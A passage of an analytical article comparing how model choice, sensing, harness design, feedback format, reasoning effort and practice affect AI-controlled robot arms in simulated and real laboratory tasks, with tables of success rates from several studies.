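Full sensing helps Haiku almost six times as much as it helps Opus, so in these tasks a good model can substitute for sensors. Even a laboratory that starts with Haiku and images alone would gain more by switching to Opus than by adding all the sensing, though Opus costs 40 times as much per token. A laboratory that already uses Opus 5.5 with images only would probably gain more from sensors than from a better model, because Argon scored only 2.8 points higher than Opus with full sensing.

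Prebuilt routines had a similarly mixed effect. Bagherieh and colleagues gave each model a second version of the harness, with functions that suggest grasps, plan a path around obstacles, pick up the object and retry if the grasp fails. The six weakest models improved, by up to 17.6 points, and the four strongest got worse, by up to 7.5. The routines return only success or failure, so a strong model lacks the information to correct what went wrong. A laboratory with a library of tested routines may therefore get decent results from a cheap model, but it should check whether the library still helps when it buys a better one.

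### From simulated groceries to real arms

The simulation leaves out many of the physical errors that make a real bench difficult. Its sensors are either exact or missing, and the simulation pauses while the model generates a response. On a real bench, a depth camera that places a beaker 100 mm too far away could do more harm than no depth camera.

The objects (cans, fruit, mugs and tools) are also easier than labware. Nearly all are opaque, and most only have to be placed in or on something. A position reconstructed from images might be accurate enough to drop a can into a bin but not to insert a tube with 0.5 mm of clearance. In a laboratory, the loss from missing sensors could well be larger than 7 points.

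Opus 5.5 failed in 206 of 1,200 episodes with full sensing. In 34 of these, the benchmark rejected a result that satisfied the instruction. In another 101, the object was too wide, too heavy or too thin for a standard two-finger grasp. For example, one coffee can was 102 mm wide, but the gripper opens to only 85 mm. The researchers count these grasping failures as defects of the benchmark, but a laboratory would face the same problem with a wide bottle. A more suitable gripper could have raised the success rate by up to 8.4 percentage points, slightly more than Opus gained from all the extra sensing.

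That leaves 71 failures. The agent ran out of time in 28, dropped the object in 19, hit something in 11, misread the instruction in 9 and failed to release the object in 4. The timeouts mostly followed earlier setbacks such as slips and repeated grasps. This breakdown fits the weaker bottleneck claim, that most failed runs had a correct list of steps.

On three real robots of the same type, AMP1 with Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across 12 tasks. In two of the four failures, the robot was pouring small cubes onto a plate and some landed outside it. In the other two, a bowl rolled off the table. The pouring failures are some reason for caution in laboratories, because spilled liquid, unlike cubes, usually can't be picked up again.

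The team also repeated the real trials without the two collision-recovery functions. Successes fell to 94 of 108, or 87%. Most of the difference came from packing canned food into a bin, where successes fell from nine of nine to three of nine. AMP1's overall success rate was still almost twice that of the better specialist network, so error recovery explains only a small part of its lead. But a gain of 9 points from two software functions is large compared with what sensors added in simulation.

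All the real trials with AMP1 used one model and full sensing, so they can't show whether the model or the sensing mattered more. The trend that Leet and colleagues measured is the main evidence that newer models also do better on real arms.

### The same measurement in a different form

A simple addition to the bench can do more than a new model. In *Claude plays robotics*, published in July 2026, Berman and colleagues had models control a simulated arm in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The models sent one small hand movement at a time and received images and force readings after each one. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks. On a subset of ten tasks, a pointing tool raised its success from 3 of 50 trials (6%) to 16 of 50 (32%).

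The tool is a small red X that the model can move over the image from the gripper's camera. The harness then returns the name of the object under the X and its distance. Software needs that distance, *Z*, to turn a pixel into a position. The result is reliable in the simulator but often wouldn't be for real glassware. Some of the gain may also have come from learning the object's name.

Depth maps show the same kind of distance for the whole image, but neither they nor coloured outlines of the objects changed the success rate much. Berman and colleagues suggest that the information in them was too diffuse. They saw the same pattern with walking robots, where a compass reading in degrees helped in every configuration they tested, while a depth overlay made little difference or slightly hurt performance. On a real four-legged robot with a depth overlay, one model produced a long discussion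 of the colours and then steered the robot towards the obstacles.

Depth images did help a newer model. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks on which the model had earlier outscored every published robot network. Adding depth images cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 episodes, and raised the average score, which gives partial credit, from 39.8 to 42.4 out of 100. A neural network estimated the depth from the colour images alone. Its distances were wrong by tens of centimetres, but it usually got the order of near and far surfaces right, which seems to have been enough to help. With exact depth from the simulator, the average score reached 46.0.

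The two depth results are compatible because the models and their inputs differed. Astra is newer, and it received each depth image beside the ordinary one, together with the camera's pose and focal length, whereas the earlier models saw a coloured overlay.

How a report expresses positions can matter as much as what it measures. In their simulated study of agents that repair their own programs, Chen and colleagues described the same failed attempts in several ways. With only the outcome, the agent's final program succeeded in 19% of tests. With every position given in the room's coordinates, it succeeded in 30%, and with positions given relative to the objects, in 40%. The second report contains no new facts, because an agent can calculate the gripper's pose relative to an object from the two poses in the base frame:

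*T*<sub>obj,grip</sub> = *T*<sub>base,obj</sub><sup>−1</sup> *T*<sub>base,grip</sub>.

Labelling the parts that matter, such as the ring of a wrench, brought success to 52%. Software can do the matrix calculation for every report with almost no effort. Labelling takes more work, but a laboratory could label a beaker's spout or a tube's mouth once and use the labels for years. A real bench would also need sensors good enough to supply the positions, which the simulator provides exactly.

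Perfect measurements don't guarantee success either. In another experiment, the agent first practised with the exact shape and position of every object and then switched to camera data. On a harder version of the wrench-hanging task, its success rate stayed below 10% throughout the phase with exact data, so better calibration or depth sensing couldn't have fixed those failures. After the switch, it ended at 16%, compared with 63% for an agent that had used cameras from the start. Practising with exact data did help in other tasks, and the average success rate across all seven was 52% with that practice and 46% without it.

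### How much depends on the harness

Bagherieh and colleagues conclude that the model matters far more than any change to the harness. That is true of the changes they made to AMP1, but their comparison with Astranomy, an NVIDIA system that also lets a language model control the arm directly, suggests a larger role for the harness. On the same 30 RoboLab tasks with the same model, Opus 5.5, Astranomy succeeded in 25.3% of episodes and AMP1 in 84.7%. This 59-point gap is larger than the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5.

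In Astranomy, the model commands one small movement at a time and can't run code. AMP1 lets the model write programs, command a whole path at once and correct a stored representation of the scene. Astranomy works much better with GPT-6 Astra, which reached 74.8% across all 120 tasks. A harness can evidently suit one model and not another, so a ranking of models in one harness may not hold in another.

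Wang and colleagues used one model, Astra, throughout and improved the harness in steps. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Harness | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Official RoboDojo harness | 29.7 |
| Keeps every image from the episode | 34.7 |
| Stops each motion after about 0.8 seconds for another look | 38.0 |
| Reports the gripper's actual opening and forces | 39.8 |
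| Adds depth estimated from the images | 42.4 |
| Lets the model run code, with no limit on its decisions | 50.3 |

The first two changes added 8.3 points without any new measurement. The early stop helped because the motion planner occasionally sent the arm on a long detour, which the model could now interrupt. After the gripper closed on a tube, the original interface repeated the opening that the model had requested, 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than the actual opening. The gripper readings showed that the fingers had stopped at 0.44 and were pressing on both sides. WetRobo's agent used the same kind of evidence to tell that it was holding the bottle cap.

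Almost all the code that Astra wrote calculated positions from pixels. In a task with three tubes and a rack, it used the camera calibration to locate the tubes and the holes, and it placed all three tubes. With depth images alone, it had scored 40 out of 100 on the same layout. The final step also removed the limit of 100 decisions, so the code may not account for all of the improvement.

Together, the changes raised success by 20.6 points with the same model and no added camera. The cost per episode rose from $3.76 after the first change to $12.53 after the last. Wang and colleagues ran each version once, on 111 episodes, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

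Most of the changes concern which existing readings the model receives, when it receives them and what it can do with them. These results make the original question less clear-cut, because such changes are not to the model or the bench in the usual sense. A laboratory should probably try them before buying a better camera or a more expensive model.

### When extra reasoning helps

Most current models can spend more or less time reasoning before they act. Bagherieh and colleagues found that more reasoning helped every model they tested. Sonnet 5.5 gained 17.2 points and Opus 5.5 gained 14.6, while Argon, which had little room to improve, gained 2.3. Berman and colleagues, however, found that reasoning made no major difference for any Claude model when controlling the arm, and that newer models did worse with more reasoning on simple control problems such as balancing a pendulum.

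Newer models may reason better about space, which would explain part of the disagreement. But Opus 4.5 was tested in both studies, and extra reasoning helped it in AMP1, so the harness must matter too. In the earlier study, a model controlling the arm could make only one small movement before the next image arrived. Long calculations had little value because the model couldn't run them as code and the next step could make them obsolete. In AMP1, the model can measure a container, plan a whole grasp, test the path in advance and revise it, so it can use an hour of human-style planning.

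AMP1's simulator also paused while the model reasoned, whereas the arm simulation in the earlier study kept running, and Opus 4.6 or 4.7 typically took between 15 and 60 seconds per turn at high effort. This timing difference probably explains less, because waiting does little harm when the arm is stationary.

The results from *JustRUA* fit this account. Before Astra could run code, Wang and colleagues tried three levels of reasoning effort. The score was 33.3 at low effort, 38.0 at medium and 37.4 at high. On the tasks that need precision, the scores were 5.3, 25.0 and 17.2. Some reasoning clearly helped with precise work, but more wasn't always better when the model could only send the next target.

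### Learning from failed attempts

Models may also differ in what they learn from a failure. Chen and colleagues had models write programs for five simulated tasks: hanging a wrench, packing syringes, meshing gears, plugging in a USB-C connector and routing a cable. Each model had the same library of skills, some of which experts had written for these tasks, and could revise its program after each of two reports.

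| Model | First program | After one report | After two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 41% | 62% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33% | 41% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 47% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% | 46% |

Programs written by people succeeded in 82% of tests. Four of the models started within four points of one another, but after two feedback reports they were as much as 35 points apart. They had the same simulated bench and the same kind of feedback, so the gap came from how they used the feedback. The models that improved most also wrote more of their own code, while the others mostly rearranged the skills in the library.

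The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. Opus 5 scored 57% with its first program at low effort and 41% at high effort, which suggests considerable random variation. Astra's poor result is hard to reconcile with its lead on RoboDojo, unless writing a program in advance and choosing each movement during the task are quite different abilities.

Better feedback also helped. With Opus 5 as the model throughout, success was 25% when the report gave only the outcome of each episode, 36% when it described each motion and 52% when it described each skill. A report on every motion omits steps such as locating an object, where the error often begins. More detail didn't always help. In the syringe task, success was 90% with the outcome alone and 50% with the report on each skill, perhaps because a syringe lying across the opening of its box already shows what went wrong.

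The wrench task illustrates both sides of the stronger bottleneck claim. Better feedback raised Opus 5's success rate from 7% to 90%. In the model comparison, though, Astra and Sonnet 5 never completed the task, even with the detailed reports. This is closer to the product formula than to the formula in which either factor is enough, because feedback helps only if the model can interpret it.

Practice can bring larger gains than either upgrade. Bagherieh and colleagues let Opus 5.5 rehearse each RoboDojo task up to 48 times and keep notes and code from its attempts. Its success rate in new layouts rose from 26.4% to 84.1%, with images as its only camera data. Haiku 5.5 reached 19.8% with notes from its own practice and 42.7% with Opus's notes. A laboratory could pay for the stronger model during practice and use the cheaper one afterwards, although the success rate would be much lower than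 if it kept using the stronger model.

These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers repeated the practice five times per task and chose the best result on a separate set of layouts. Wang and colleagues saw no clear gain on the same benchmark when Astra practised each task only once. Astra scored 37.0 with its library of self-written routines and 38.0 without it. Forty-eight rehearsals are easy to run in simulation, but on a bench each one may use up a sample and require a person to clean up afterwards.

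### What still goes wrong

Wang and colleagues examined the 21 of 42 tasks on which Astra scored below 50 with the best version of their harness. Some of these tasks had more than one cause of failure.

| Cause | Tasks affected |
|---|---|
| A strategy that didn't suit the arm | 8 |
| An unplanned collision | 6 |
| An unstable grasp | 6 |
| An unclear instruction or scoring rule | 5 |

The most common cause of failure is poor physical reasoning, rather than a missing measurement or a misunderstanding of the task. Astra aimed for the right result but chose movements that didn't suit its arms, and a better camera wouldn't reveal the arms' limits. For example, it tried to pour forwards, which that arm does badly, when tilting the container to the side would have worked. In a game task, it tried to flip a tile and place it with the same arm, which can't reach both positions.

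Even when a demonstration corrected Astra's plan, the run could still fail. After seeing an expert pass the tile from one arm to the other, Astra copied the handover, but it then knocked over the row of tiles with the last push and scored zero. The collisions and unstable grasps have more mixed causes. Astra misjudged the size of the arm or of what it was holding, and round or irregular objects slipped out of the gripper. Accurate shape models would help with both problems, but each object would need its own.

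No planner can overcome certain failures unless it can react to them. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, added faults to a simulated task in which an arm moves a red block to a target. The language model Llama-3 and a script that knew the block's true position each attempted the same episodes with the same faults. The results below leave out a test that corrupted the language model's text, because the script didn't produce text.

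| Condition | Language model | Script |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Out-of-date position | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Slipping grip | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Commands shifted out of reach | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Out-of-date position and slipping grip | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Each succeeded in 33 of 60 episodes, and they failed in the same episodes. Only a better grip or correct coordinates would raise the success rate in this setting; even a perfect plan would not. The out-of-date position did no harm because it was off by only 2.5 cm, which the gripper could tolerate.

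The perfect agreement is less surprising given that both planners chose all their actions at the start, with no feedback on the results, and the same random numbers decided when the block would slip. Neither could grasp it again or detect that the arm was going to the wrong place, whereas AMP1 detected a shift of a few centimetres on a real arm and corrected for it. Llama-3 is also an old model, though a newer one could hardly have done better under these rules. Joy shows that an open-loop system makes little use of a good model. Once the model gets feedback on what happened, recovering from the same fault depends partly on the model.

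### Plans that fail before the robot moves

In nearly all of these experiments, people had already made the task feasible. They chose the objects, wrote a clear instruction and often described how the result would be scored. Such tests can show that a wrong list of steps rarely causes failure in simple tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can plan a chemistry experiment.

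The results there are much worse. In the stress test mentioned earlier, Guo, Sun and colleagues' *Stress-testing large language model agents in a robotic chemistry laboratory* (2026), experts judged only 24.9% of the 607 protocols executable. About 456 were therefore unusable however well the equipment worked. Xu and colleagues summarise the difficulty as respecting vessels, volumes and safety. Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, also found that models showed weak practical judgement on its own protocol benchmark.

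This kind of planning has more constraints than putting a banana in a bowl. A protocol can list sensible chemical steps in the right order and still require more liquid than the vessel holds. It's debatable whether that is a failure of abstract reasoning, since the model may know the chemistry and lack only the details of the equipment. Either way, the fault is in the plan, and calibrating the arm won't correct it. Xu and colleagues had so few planning problems at Notre Dame because the task description gave the agent its target amounts, tolerances and a way to check each step.

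Suppose 24.9% of protocols are executable and the equipment completes 90% of those. Then 22% of all runs succeed, by the product formula. Perfect equipment would raise this to 25%, whereas doubling the share of executable protocols would raise it to 45% with the equipment unchanged.
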